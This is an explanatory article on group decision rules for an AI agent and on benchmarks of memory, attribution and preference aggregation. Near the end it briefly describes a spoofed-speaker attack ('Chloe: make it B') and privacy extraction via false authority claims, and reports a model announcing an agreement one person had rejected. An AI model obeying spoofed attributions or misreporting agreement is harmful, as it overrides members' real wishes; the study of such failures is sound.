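Whether it is cautious to start with no supporters depends on how the group words the question. Once everyone counts as A or B, "A if at least two others want A, otherwise B" means the same as "B if at least three others want B, otherwise A". The thresholds 0, 2, 2, 3, 5 for A therefore become 5, 3, 3, 2, 0 for B. If we now start with no supporters of B, only Eve is added, and A wins by 4 to 1, which reverses the earlier result even though the members' wishes haven't changed.

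Building up from nobody therefore favours whichever action the group treats as the default. That is reasonable if A means spending money and B means keeping it, since people who say "only if others join" usually don't want to commit alone. If A and B are two restaurants, the group has no such reason to favour either.

Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, chose the largest solution instead. In their method, MaxParC, each voter rates every option from 0 to 100. A rating of 30 means the voter approves of the option if fewer than 30% of voters don't approve of it. For each option, the method finds the largest group of approvers whose conditions all hold.

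The thresholds 0, 2, 2, 3, 5 correspond to ratings such as 90, 50, 50, 30 and 0. The method sorts the ballots from lowest to highest rating and finds the first whose rating is greater than the percentage of ballots before it. Eve's 0 fails because it is not greater than 0%. Dev's 30 passes because one of the five ballots, or 20%, comes before his. Dev and everyone who gave a higher rating therefore approve, which gives the same four supporters as starting with everybody and removing people.

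Heitzig and Simmons want to help groups find compromises, which may need several people to give up their favourite at once. MaxParC makes this safe by letting a voter's approval count only when enough others approve too. It then draws one ballot at random and, from the options that ballot approves, chooses the one with the most approval overall. Unlike majority rule, this leaves a minority some chance of winning. In simulations of more than 2.5 million decisions, voters' average satisfaction was about 61% under MaxParC and 67% under four common majority methods, on a scale where 100% means getting one's favourite. Heitzig and Simmons consider this a small loss in exchange for sharing power more equally.

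A third treatment favours neither action. The agent fills in only the votes that the rules determine and leaves the rest blank. With thresholds 0, 2, 2, 3 and 5, it records A for Ana and B for Eve, but leaves Ben, Chloe and Dev blank because their votes depend on one another. The vote is then tied 1–1, and the group's ordinary tie-break decides.

### Delegation loops

"Whatever Ben wants" is the basic instruction of *liquid democracy*, a voting system in which people vote directly or delegate their vote to someone else, who may delegate it again. If Ana delegates to Ben and Ben to Chloe, Chloe casts three votes. Chloe hasn't overridden anyone, because Ana and Ben chose to delegate their votes and can take them back. But Ana chose only Ben, and she may not like that he passed her vote to Chloe.

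If Chloe delegates to Ana, the three form a *delegation cycle* (unrelated to the majority cycles that can arise when a group ranks three options). It would be consistent to count all three as A or all three as B, but liquid democracy systems usually do neither. *Votiverse* (2026), a design for a voting platform, counts everyone in a cycle as abstaining unless one of them votes directly, which breaks the cycle.

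Many researchers have treated cycles as a flaw and looked for ways to remove them, but people who run these systems disagree. In *Circular Delegations*, Behrens (2015) writes about LiquidFeedback, a platform he helped develop, and calls cycles a "nonexistent problem". If nobody in the cycle votes, the members have not voted, and as soon as one does, that member's vote also counts for the others.

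People may even form cycles on purpose. According to *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* (2025), two people can delegate to each other as insurance against forgetting to vote. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each vote directly in half of all decisions, independently. If Ana delegates to Ben, Ben to Chloe, and Chloe to nobody, the group loses Chloe's vote half the time, Ben's a quarter of the time and Ana's an eighth of the time, an average of 0.875 votes per decision. If Chloe instead delegates to Ana, the group loses votes only when all three are absent, and the average falls to 0.375.

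Brill, Colley and colleagues (2026), in *Cycles in Liquid Democracy*, modeled this mathematically. Voters have positions on a line, such as left to right in politics, and prefer representatives close to them. Each voter takes part with a fixed probability and names a *default delegate*, who gets the vote only if the voter doesn't take part. Suppose acceptance is mutual, so Ana would accept Ben as her representative exactly when he would accept her, and nobody is certain to vote or certain not to. Brill and colleagues proved that when no voter can do better by changing delegate, every connected set of two or more voters contains exactly one cycle.

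They found a case with only three voters that has no such stable arrangement, although one always exists if chains are limited to two people. The problem seems rare in practice. When simulated voters revised their delegations in turn, all 20,000 test cases with mutual acceptance settled. But *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025), which uses a different model, describes conditions under which people who change deleg

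ates only when it benefits them never stop changing.

The argument for cycles depends on a stream of separate decisions, in each of which somebody in the loop is likely to vote. Standing instructions are different because they stay in force. If Chloe gives a direct B, all three slots count as B until it expires. Her delegation to Ana then takes effect again, and all three slots go blank on the same day. The agent should therefore warn Ana and Ben as well as Chloe before her instruction ends.

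Software already applies threshold rules of this kind. On the Internet Computer, a blockchain network, people vote on proposals through accounts called neurons. The network's guide *Following* explains that a neuron can follow up to 15 others on each topic. It votes yes if more than half of them vote yes, votes no if at least half vote no, and otherwise doesn't vote. A neuron that follows ten others therefore votes no if they split five to five. DFINITY's support page *If I configure my neuron A to follow my neuron B* confirms that following works in chains, so if A follows B and B follows C, a vote by C can trigger B's vote and then A's.

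### Ballots that refer to other ballots

*Unravelling multi-agent ranked delegations* (Colley, Grandi and Novaro, 2021) lets voters write much richer conditions. Each ballot is a ranked list of rules that ends with a plain vote. Ana could submit: "A if most of Ben, Chloe and Dev want A; failing that, whatever Eve wants; failing that, B."

To count the ballots, the system picks one entry from each so that it can work out the votes one at a time, without circular dependencies. It can apply a rule before it knows everyone's vote. For example, if Ben and Chloe both want A, then most of Ben, Chloe and Dev want A whatever Dev says. Colley and colleagues proved that once the system has picked the entries, the order in which it works out the votes doesn't change them.

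The difficulty is choosing the entries. Suppose Ana's ballot is "whatever Ben wants; failing that, B", and Ben's is "whatever Ana wants; failing that, A". The system can't use both first choices. Colley and colleagues propose six procedures, which give different answers:

| Procedure | How it chooses | Ana and Ben's votes |
|---|---|---|
| MinSum | Goes as little as possible down the ballots in total | Both A or both B, tied |
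| MinMax | Keeps the lowest-ranked entry it uses as high as possible | Both A, both B, or Ana B and Ben A, tied |
| Two greedy procedures without random choice | Go down all unresolved ballots together | Ana B, Ben A |
| Two greedy procedures with random choice | Go down one unresolved ballot, picked at random | Both A or both B, at random |

A fallback guarantees an answer, but the group still has to choose whose fallback to use. If both fallbacks apply, Ana and Ben vote on opposite sides, although each asked to vote with the other.

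*Unravelling Expressive Delegations* (Tyrovolas, Constantinescu and Elkind, 2023) gives a test for when the agent needs no fallback. If all the chosen rules are monotone, the agent can work out the votes one at a time exactly when there is only one consistent solution. If the agent gets stuck on such rules, they allow more than one consistent solution.

If the rules aren't monotone, the agent can get stuck even when there is only one consistent solution. Suppose Ana wants whatever Ben wants, Ben wants A if Ana or Chloe does, and Chloe wants the opposite of Ana. The only solution is A for Ana and Ben and B for Chloe, but the agent can't fill in anyone's choice until it has filled in someone else's.

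Rich ballots can also take too long to count. Colley and colleagues showed that the problems behind MinSum and MinMax are NP-complete when voters may use any combination of "and", "or" and "not", but that a computer can solve them quickly if each rule names just one person. Their four greedy procedures are quick in both cases. Tyrovolas and colleagues found exactly where the difficulty begins for monotone rules. MinSum becomes hard once voters can write a rule as simple as "A if Ben or Chloe wants A", even if each ballot has only two entries. MinMax stays easy if the rules use only "and" or only "or", but becomes hard when voters can use both. Rules that follow a majority of several people make both problems hard.

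This hardly matters for five people. If each ballot has two entries, there are only 32 ways to choose one from each, and the agent can try them all. Large groups can use plain thresholds without a ranked list, because the agent can start with nobody and add members as their thresholds are met, which takes at most one step per member.

### Conditions that reward misleading instructions

Rules that oppose another member can give members a reason to ask for something they don't want. Suppose Ana and Dev want A, Eve wants B, and Ben and Chloe have each asked for the opposite of whatever Ana asks for. If Ana asks for A, Ben and Chloe count as B, and B wins by 3 to 2. If she asks for B, they count as A, and A wins by 3 to 2. Colley and colleagues give a three-person example of this, and Tyrovolas and colleagues cite the same danger as a reason to permit only monotone rules.

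Ranked ballots can cause a milder version of this problem even if every rule is monotone. Tyrovolas and colleagues ask whether a voter who wants A can do harm by replacing a complicated ballot with a plain vote for A. Under MinSum, this can't happen if each rule names one person, but it can if voters may combine two people with "and" or "or". The harm occurs because the plain vote changes which entries MinSum uses on other people's ballots.

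Thresholds without ranked lists avoid the problem. A member who replaces a threshold with a plain A lowers the threshold to 0, which can add supporters to both the smallest and the largest solution but cannot remove any.

### What to allow

A group has four main options for conditions on other members.

| Policy | If Ana copies Ben and Ben opposes Ana | If Ana and Ben each want A only if the other does | Main drawback |
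|---|---|---|---|
| Ban conditions on others | Both have to choose for themselves | Both have to choose for themselves | Members who want to move together must watch each other |
| Allow thresholds only | The agent refuses Ben's rule | Both B or both A, depending on where the agent starts | The group has to choose a starting point |
| Require a plain fallback | One or both use their fallback | One or both use their fallback | The group has to choose whose fallback applies |
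| Report the deadlock | The agent tells them | The agent tells them | The agent has to wait, or follow a default |

A ban is the simplest policy and keeps every result proved for plain instructions. But members can still act on what the others want. Ben can wait until two people have asked for A and then ask for it himself. The loop then runs through the members' behaviour instead of the agent's record, so it takes longer and may never settle. A ban works best in a small group whose members talk to each other anyway.

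Requiring a fallback is most useful when the agent must act immediately and can't reach anyone. For such cases, the group should choose a procedure that doesn't depend on chance or message order, such as having everyone in an unresolved loop use their own fallback.

For most groups, thresholds combined with reporting probably work best. The agent finds the smallest and largest solutions and applies majority rule to each. If both give the same action, so does every solution between them, and the agent can take it. For example, if Ana, Ben and Chloe want A, while Dev and Eve each want it only if all four others do, A has either three supporters or five and wins in both cases.

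If the two give different actions, as with thresholds 0, 2, 2, 3, 5, the agent can write to Ben, Chloe and Dev: "If all three of you join Ana, A wins by 4 to 1. If you don't, B wins by 4 to 1. Do you want to join her?" Until they answer, the agent follows the default the group chose in advance. The message reveals how many people would support A, and roughly who, so a group that keeps its instructions private would also have to agree to this disclosure.

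## Whether present AI systems can keep the record

Every rule so far depends on an accurate record of what each member currently wants. Keeping that record is hard because people write to an agent in ordinary language, often while talking with each other. The agent has to work out whose instruction each message contains, replace only that person's earlier instruction, notice when an instruction has lapsed or its condition has been met, and combine the instructions that remain. If the agent had an independent 90% chance of getting each step right, it would get all four right only about 66% of the time.

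Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately and on different models, so their scores can't be combined into a single figure for the whole job. The scores do show which parts a language model handles well and which would be safer to give to an ordinary program.

### Whose instruction it is, and what it replaces

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so for long histories developers often add a *memory system*, which stores notes on past conversations and looks up the relevant ones when someone asks a question. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *GroupMemBench*, tested how well such systems work for a group. They had GPT-5 write about 120,000 messages of workplace chat in four fields, including healthcare and finance. The characters had different jobs and ways of speaking, argued in threads and sometimes reversed a decision. Each test question came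 from a particular member, because the right answer could depend on who was asking.

The table gives the percentage of questions the agent answered correctly with each system. The first-person questions test whether the agent can connect "I" with the right member.

| System | What it does with the chat | All questions | First-person questions | Questions about changed decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
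| Hindsight | Extracts notes and rewrites them over time | 46.0 | 40.8 | 17.8 |
| BM25 | Keeps the messages and searches them by keyword | 43.2 | 40.8 | 25.2 |
| HippoRAG | Links people and things in a graph | 39.7 | 42.9 | 27.1 |
| A-Mem | Links notes to one another | 35.1 | 46.9 | 22.4 |
| MemGPT | Moves text between a working memory and an archive | 28.2 | 28.6 | 17.8 |
| Mem0 | Extracts short facts | 25.7 | 20.4 | 4.7 |

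BM25, a decades-old search method that is easy to set up, beat four of the five memory systems overall. Developers had built those five for conversations with one user, where it usually makes sense to overwrite an old statement with a newer one that contradicts it. In a group, overwriting can let Eve's B erase Ana's A, which amounts to following the newest-instruction rule. Yang and colleagues describe overwriting as a general weakness of such systems, but they found that Mem0 had the opposite problem. It added new statements without removing the obsolete ones, so an agent that counted the stored statements would be keeping a tally of old and new ones together.

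Most failures happened before the model tried to answer. Depending on the system, the message containing the answer never reached the model in 41% to 79% of questions. The model had the message and still answered wrongly in only 7% to 24%.

These scores probably understate how well the systems would do in an ordinary group chat. The researchers tried each question on an agent with a standard search tool, made it harder and retried it if the agent answered correctly, and kept only questions that the agent got wrong. They also had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, write the memory systems' notes. The test is therefore better for comparing systems than for estimating how often one would fail in use.

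The 27.1% for changed decisions comes from questions about decisions that a whole group reversed, such as a moved deadline, and some of those questions ask for the old date or the reason for the change. So it doesn't directly measure whether an agent can let Chloe replace her own instruction, either. When Chloe switches from A to B, the agent has to update the instruction it holds for her even if the group's decision stays the same.

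### A separate history for each person

*SPEAKERMEM-R1* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a memory system that is much closer to the per-person rule. The system keeps every message word for word under its speaker's name. It also keeps short records about each person and about the group. Each record has a *source* (who supplied the information) and an *owner* (whom it concerns). When Chloe reports that Eve wants B too, the source is Chloe and the owner is Eve.

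When new messages arrive, a language model proposes adding a record, updating one or doing nothing, and ordinary code checks the proposal. An update must name the record it replaces, and the new version keeps the same owner. The old version stays in the store, linked to the new one, so the agent can look up either Chloe's latest position or how she reached it. Each person then has a separate chain of updates, provided the model picks the right chain.

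The researchers also trained a small model to write these records. Part of its training score was 0.8 times the average accuracy across owners plus 0.2 times the lowest accuracy for any one owner. If the records were perfect for four of five owners but useless for Eve, this part would be 0.64, although the average is 0.8. This weighting suits a group in which a quiet member's vote counts as much as a talkative one's. On 305 questions, training raised the agent's accuracy from 57.4% to 68.2%, compared with 71.5% when a much larger model wrote the records.

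Zheng and colleagues compared the full system with others on GroupMemBench and two more collections of group conversations, SocialMemBench and EverMemBench. They ran the comparison with two language models.

| Test | Language model | SpeakerMem-R1 | Best rival memory or search method | Model reads the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupMemBench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 47.9% | 44.6% (BM25) | Too long |
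| GroupMemBench | GPT-5.6-luna | 42.7% | 46.2% (BM25) | Too long |
| SocialMemBench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69.2% | 56.8% (A-Mem) | 69.4% |
| SocialMemBench | GPT-5.6-luna | 64.4% | 61.3% (HippoRAG) | 71.3% |
| EverMemBench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.9% | 52.5% (BM25) | Too long |
| EverMemBench | GPT-5.6-luna | 60.0% | 57.6% (HippoRAG) | Too long |

For DeepSeek, these are the better results of two versions of SpeakerMem-R1, which differ in whether the agent may search a second time. The system usually beat its rivals, but with GPT-5.6-luna, keyword search did better on GroupMemBench. When the whole conversation fitted into the model's context, giving the model all of it worked as well or better. Five people choosing between A and B may never write enough to need a memory system.

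On a public leaderboard for EverMemBench, SpeakerMem-R1 answered 80.2% of the questions about updates correctly, and a rival system, EverOS, answered 84.7%. Poor scores on changed decisions in GroupMemBench therefore don't show a general limit on what present systems can do. But Zheng and colleagues assume that the system already has a reliable membership list and knows who sent each message, and they list aliases and membership changes as unsolved problems.

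### Noticing that an instruction no longer fits

People often mention a change in their circumstances without mentioning the instruction it affects. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant about cycling to work every day and, months later, asks how to recover from a broken leg. The user never says that the cycling has stopped, but an assistant that now suggests a bike route has failed to infer this.

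They wrote 400 such cases, each with a single user, and hid the two key conversations among unrelated ones. In half of the question types, the new fact concerned the same matter as the old one, as when someone who lived in Seattle sets up utilities in Portland. In the others it concerned a different matter, as with the leg and the commute. For each case they asked whether the old fact still held, asked a second question that assumed it did, and made an ordinary request for help that depended on the new fact.

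| System | Recognises that the old fact has changed | Rejects a question that assumes the old fact | Uses the new fact unprompted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem, a memory system | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem, their repair | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

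Later models may do better than Gemini-3.1-pro, released in February 2026, and GPT-5.4, released that March. The questions that assume the outdated fact matter most for a group. If Eve writes, "Since Ana still wants A, can you book it?" an agent may accept the premise even though Ana has changed her mind.

LightMem shows how this happens. It found the new evidence for 77.5% of the questions that asked about the old fact or assumed it. When the questions assumed the old fact, the agent answered wrongly in 99% of the cases where it had the new evidence. The problem began when the new evidence arrived, because LightMem retrieved the old entry for comparison in 60.5% of cases but marked only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update. Both the old and new facts therefore stayed in memory.

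When a message arrives, CUPMem, the researchers' prototype, uses a language model to find stored facts that the news might affect, including facts on other subjects. The model decides whether to keep, retire or replace each one, or mark it as unknown. The agent may then rely only on facts that are still active. With the same small model, accuracy rose from 8.7% to 68.0%. CUPMem was still weak at acting on the new fact without a prompt, scoring 32% for changes in the same matter and 43% for changes in another.

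For a group, the "unknown" mark is the most useful of CUPMem's four choices. Suppose A is a cycling trip and Ana, who asked for it, mentions that she has broken her leg. An agent that moved her slot to B would be voting in her place, because she might still want the others to go. The agent should ask her, as it would about a very old instruction. STALE's results bear on whether it would notice that it needed to ask.

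Changing an instruction can also invalidate conclusions the agent has drawn from it. Suppose Ana's choice of A gives it a majority, so the agent notes "the group wants A" and drafts an order. If Ana switches to B, the note is wrong and the draft may be too. The system described by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *PACMI* stores links between such records. When new evidence replaces a record, the system deletes nothing, but marks the conclusions drawn from that record as needing verification and the decisions based on those conclusions as history.

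PACMI answered 99% of 300 questions correctly, compared with 90% for the best rival method. But the researchers supplied the links by hand, and a real agent would have to find them itself. Following the links also contributed little to the answers. Without that step, the system made 11 errors instead of 3, a difference just short of statistical significance. Checking whether a question assumed something outdated helped much more. On the 100 questions designed to test this, errors rose from 3 to 50 without the check.

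The comparison also shows the danger of having a model rewrite records in place. That method answered every question about the present correctly but only 42% of those about the past, because the rewriting had destroyed the old values. Rewriting would also destroy the history a group keeps for settling disputes.

### Noticing that a condition has come true

Psychologists call remembering to do something at the right moment *prospective memory*. An agent needs it to follow instructions like "A until Friday" and "B if the price rises", because nobody will prompt it when Friday arrives or the price rises.

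*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 1,265 short tasks. In one, a user puts a cello in the boot of a taxi, talks about other things and then says they have arrived. The assistant should remind them about the cello. In some versions the user makes another request at the same moment, and in others the problem has already been resolved, so the assistant should not bring it up.

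With its reasoning effort set to high, GPT-5.2 gave the reminder in 98.2% of the plain cases and 91.6% of those with a competing request, but it stayed silent in only 43.9% of the cases where it should have. GPT-4o missed more reminders but was better at staying silent. It gave the reminder in 62.9% of the plain cases and 22.3% of those with a competing request, and correctly stayed silent in 82.7% of cases. When serving a group, an agent like GPT-4o might carry on with A after the price rose, while one like GPT-5.2 might count Chloe as wanting B after the price had gone back down.

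GPT-4o's success rate at giving reminders fell from more than 90% to less than 40% as conversations grew to 100,000 *tokens* (words or parts of words), but forgetting wasn't the main cause. When Zhang and colleagues asked it directly where the cello was, or an equivalent question, at least 98% of its answers were correct even at that length.

Asking explicitly for a reminder helped a lot. In tasks about tracking where things stood, GPT-4.1 gave 57.4% of reminders when the user only mentioned the fact and 100% when the user asked for a warning. With 40,000 tokens of conversation, the figures were 31.5% and 80.6%. Members' conditional instructions are usually explicit, so the higher figures are more relevant here. But even when the user asked explicitly, a competing request cut GPT-4.1's success in the shorter conversations to 60.2%, and busy group chats contain many competing requests.

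Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, put agents through a simulated week with 80 decision points. At each one, the agent chose an everyday activity and decided whether any of its postponed tasks was due. The options included decoys, and the user sometimes cancelled or rescheduled a task. The researchers scored each agent with a measure called *F1*:

F1 = 2 × correct actions ÷ (actions taken + actions due)

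An agent that does everything at every step scores badly on this measure, and so does one that does nothing. The best of eight setups, in which the agent could switch on a periodic reminder to check for changes, averaged 65.1% across eight models. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% with it. (The paper's abstract gives the 65.1% average as GPT-5.4's own result.)

Averaged over the models, agents in every setup carried out at most half of the tasks that had changed since the user set them, and at most half of those that ran from one day to another. The week contained only seven tasks that ran across days, so the figures for those are rough. Agents did worst on tasks where they had to look something up, such as a new email, to learn that the task was due, catching at most about 17% of them. Checking more often didn't solve the problem. A team of agents made 1,661 lookups over the eight runs, compared with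 130 in the setup with the optional reminder, and caught 5% of these tasks.

Newer work suggests that a separate list of pending tasks would help. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents PRO-MEMORY, a system that keeps such a list. Each entry has a goal, an optional condition, the messages that support it and a label marking the task as one-off or recurring. The agent removes a task if the user withdraws it, and removes one-off tasks after acting on them. In one PM-Bench case, the user cancels a call to an insurance desk. An agent using A-Mem later proposes the call anyway, while one using PRO-MEMORY stays silent.

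PRO-MEMORY raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 score on PM-Bench from 52% to 76%. In those runs the agent also received feedback on its mistakes after each simulated day, which a household assistant wouldn't normally get. PRO-MEMORY raised GPT-4o's score from 48% to 70% without that feedback.

### Combining what several people want

Once the agent has the right instructions, it has to choose an action based on them. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on this and related tasks, using a benchmark called Muses-Bench. In the instruction test, a model receives requests from several people with different levels of authority. For example, a chief executive might order a project stopped while an engineer asks to continue it. The model must list the requests it accepts, favoring the higher-ranking person in any conflict, and then carry them out.

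The researchers used F1 to score which requests a model accepted. If three requests are valid and a model accepts those three and one it should have refused, it scores 2 × 3 ÷ (4 + 3), or 86%. They scored execution separately, using simple requirements such as a word limit.

| Model | Choosing requests (F1) | Carrying them out | Arranging a meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 97.3% | 93.4% | 64.8% |
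| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 96.9% | 93.1% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9% | 89.3% | 68.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0% | 92.2% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-IT | 83.8% | 57.9% | 42.1% |
| Grok-3-Mini | 68.2% | 88.4% | 49.0% |

The best models were good at both parts, though their execution was worse when requests conflicted. GPT-5.6-Sol's execution fell from 94.2% with compatible requests to 86.8% with conflicting ones, and Qwen3.5-397B's fell from 92.4% to 82.0%. Smaller models had larger drops, with Claude-Haiku-4.5 falling from 86% to 62%.

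These figures are encouraging for a company with a clear chain of command, but the group of five has a different problem. In the instruction test, the model receives every request at once, labelled with its author, and only has to identify which author ranks higher. Under majority rule, it would have to find each member's latest instruction among many messages and count those instructions equally. Yang and colleagues say they tested whether models follow stated policies and left the general problem of combining preferences for later work.

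Their meeting test comes closer to measuring whether an agent can keep a record over time. People reveal when they are free over several turns, and the agent has to find a time that suits everyone who must attend. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 80.1% of cases overall, 85.2% when people gave their full availability at the start and 75.0% when they gave only part of it. Llama-3-70B sometimes announced an agreement even though one person had already said they couldn't come. Larger groups took more turns and failed more often.

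The way these models receive messages is also a weakness. The interfaces that the researchers used had no separate roles for different people, so the researchers put everyone's words into one block of text and labelled each part with a name. If an agent in real use takes names from the text, Eve could type "Chloe: make it B" and the agent might treat it as Chloe's instruction. In another test, simulated users tried to get confidential data with tricks such as false claims of authority, and Claude-Sonnet-5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth.

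### Storing the profile or inferring it

One way to build the agent is to give a language model the whole transcript and ask what the group wants. The model infers the current profile afresh each time. The alternative is to have the model read each message once and turn it into a short entry, such as "Chloe, action, B, no end date". A program then puts the entry into Chloe's slot and applies the aggregation rule.

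| Task | Language model infers the profile | Program stores the slots |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Reads names in the transcript | Takes the author from the account that sent the message |
| Replacement | Judges which messages still count | Writes only to the author's slot |
| Expiry | Has to notice the date | Compares the end date with the clock |
| Conditions | Has to remember to check | Runs the check before every action |
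| Combination | Counts the instructions | Calculates *f* |
| Unclear wording | Can use the whole conversation | Depends on how the model read the message |

The program removes most opportunities for the errors the benchmarks found. It can check the supplier's price before every order without a reminder, and it stores no note about the majority that could go out of date. The results for CUPMem, SpeakerMem-R1 and PRO-MEMORY are consistent with this, since each improved a language model's performance by keeping an explicit record outside the model. But those systems still rely on a language model to judge what a message changes, so their scores don't show how well a program with fixed slots would do.

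The weak point is still the model's reading of each message. Suppose Chloe writes "I could live with B" and the model records it as a request for B. The program will count it as one until she writes again. A model that rereads the transcript might get it right the next day, but it might also misread a message it had read correctly before. The group can limit the damage by keeping the original messages beside the slots and sending each author a short confirmation, such as "Your instruction is now B."

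Close votes need a very accurate record. Suppose the agent has an independent 5% chance of getting each of the five slots wrong, and each mistake turns an A into a B or the reverse. If the real split is 4 to 1, the agent takes the wrong action about 1.3% of the time. If it is 3 to 2, the agent does so about 13% of the time, or about 3% if the error rate for each slot falls to 1%.

Having a program apply the rules doesn't solve every problem either. Yang and colleagues tried spelling out the policy in the prompt and filtering requests outside the model. The effects varied, and they warn against assuming that either method is enough. A program can guarantee that Eve's message never changes Ana's slot, but not that an agent told to do A does it properly.

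### A shuffle test

A group can test directly whether its agent responds to speaking order:

1. Write a conversation in which the author and meaning of every message are clear.
2. Make many copies that mix the authors' messages in different orders, keeping each author's own messages in sequence.
3. Start the agent afresh on each copy and record the action it chooses.
4. Count how often the action differs from the one it chose for the original conversation.

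The earlier twelve-message example would work. Ana and Ben write once each, Chloe twice, Dev three times and Eve five times, which allows 332,640 different orders. An agent that follows the per-person rule does A in all of them. An agent that follows the newest-instruction rule does B in the original order because Eve speaks last. A random shuffle puts a message from Ana, Ben or Dev last 5 times in 12, so this agent's action changes in about 42% of shuffles. If an agent's action doesn't change in 300 random shuffles, its true rate of change on that conversation is probably below 1%.

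Language models can give different answers to identical text, so the group should also run the original conversation many times. If the action varies in 5% of those runs and in 15% of the shuffled ones, most of the variation in the shuffled runs comes from the order. Each message also has to keep its meaning when it moves. "I agree with Ben" means something else if Ben hasn't spoken yet, and an instruction that lasts "until tomorrow" changes if it moves to another day.

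An agent that always does A would pass this test, and so would one that tallies every message. The group therefore also needs to compare the agent's actions with the correct one and run a second test, in which it deletes every message its author later replaced. The second test exposes the tallying agent, whose action changes from B to A in the twelve-message example.

If an agent is supposed to treat members equally, the group can also test it by swapping names throughout, so that everything Ana wrote now comes from Eve and everything Eve wrote comes from Ana. Under majority rule, the swap should change nothing. Yang and colleagues suggest that models may favour assertive wording or people in prominent roles.

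Having the agent write out the current profile before it acts makes its mistakes easier to diagnose. If Chloe's slot holds Eve's instruction, the agent has mixed up who gave which instruction. If it holds Chloe's old instruction, the agent has missed her revision. If all five slots are right but the action is wrong, the mistake is in the counting, which a program can do instead.

An agent with stored slots can fail the shuffle test too. If the model is given the whole conversation when it turns Chloe's message into an entry, Eve's preceding message may affect how it interprets Chloe's. The safest arrangement is to give it only Chloe's new message and her earlier ones. If she writes "same as Ben", the model can store that as a conditional instruction, and the program can look up Ben's slot when it needs to act.
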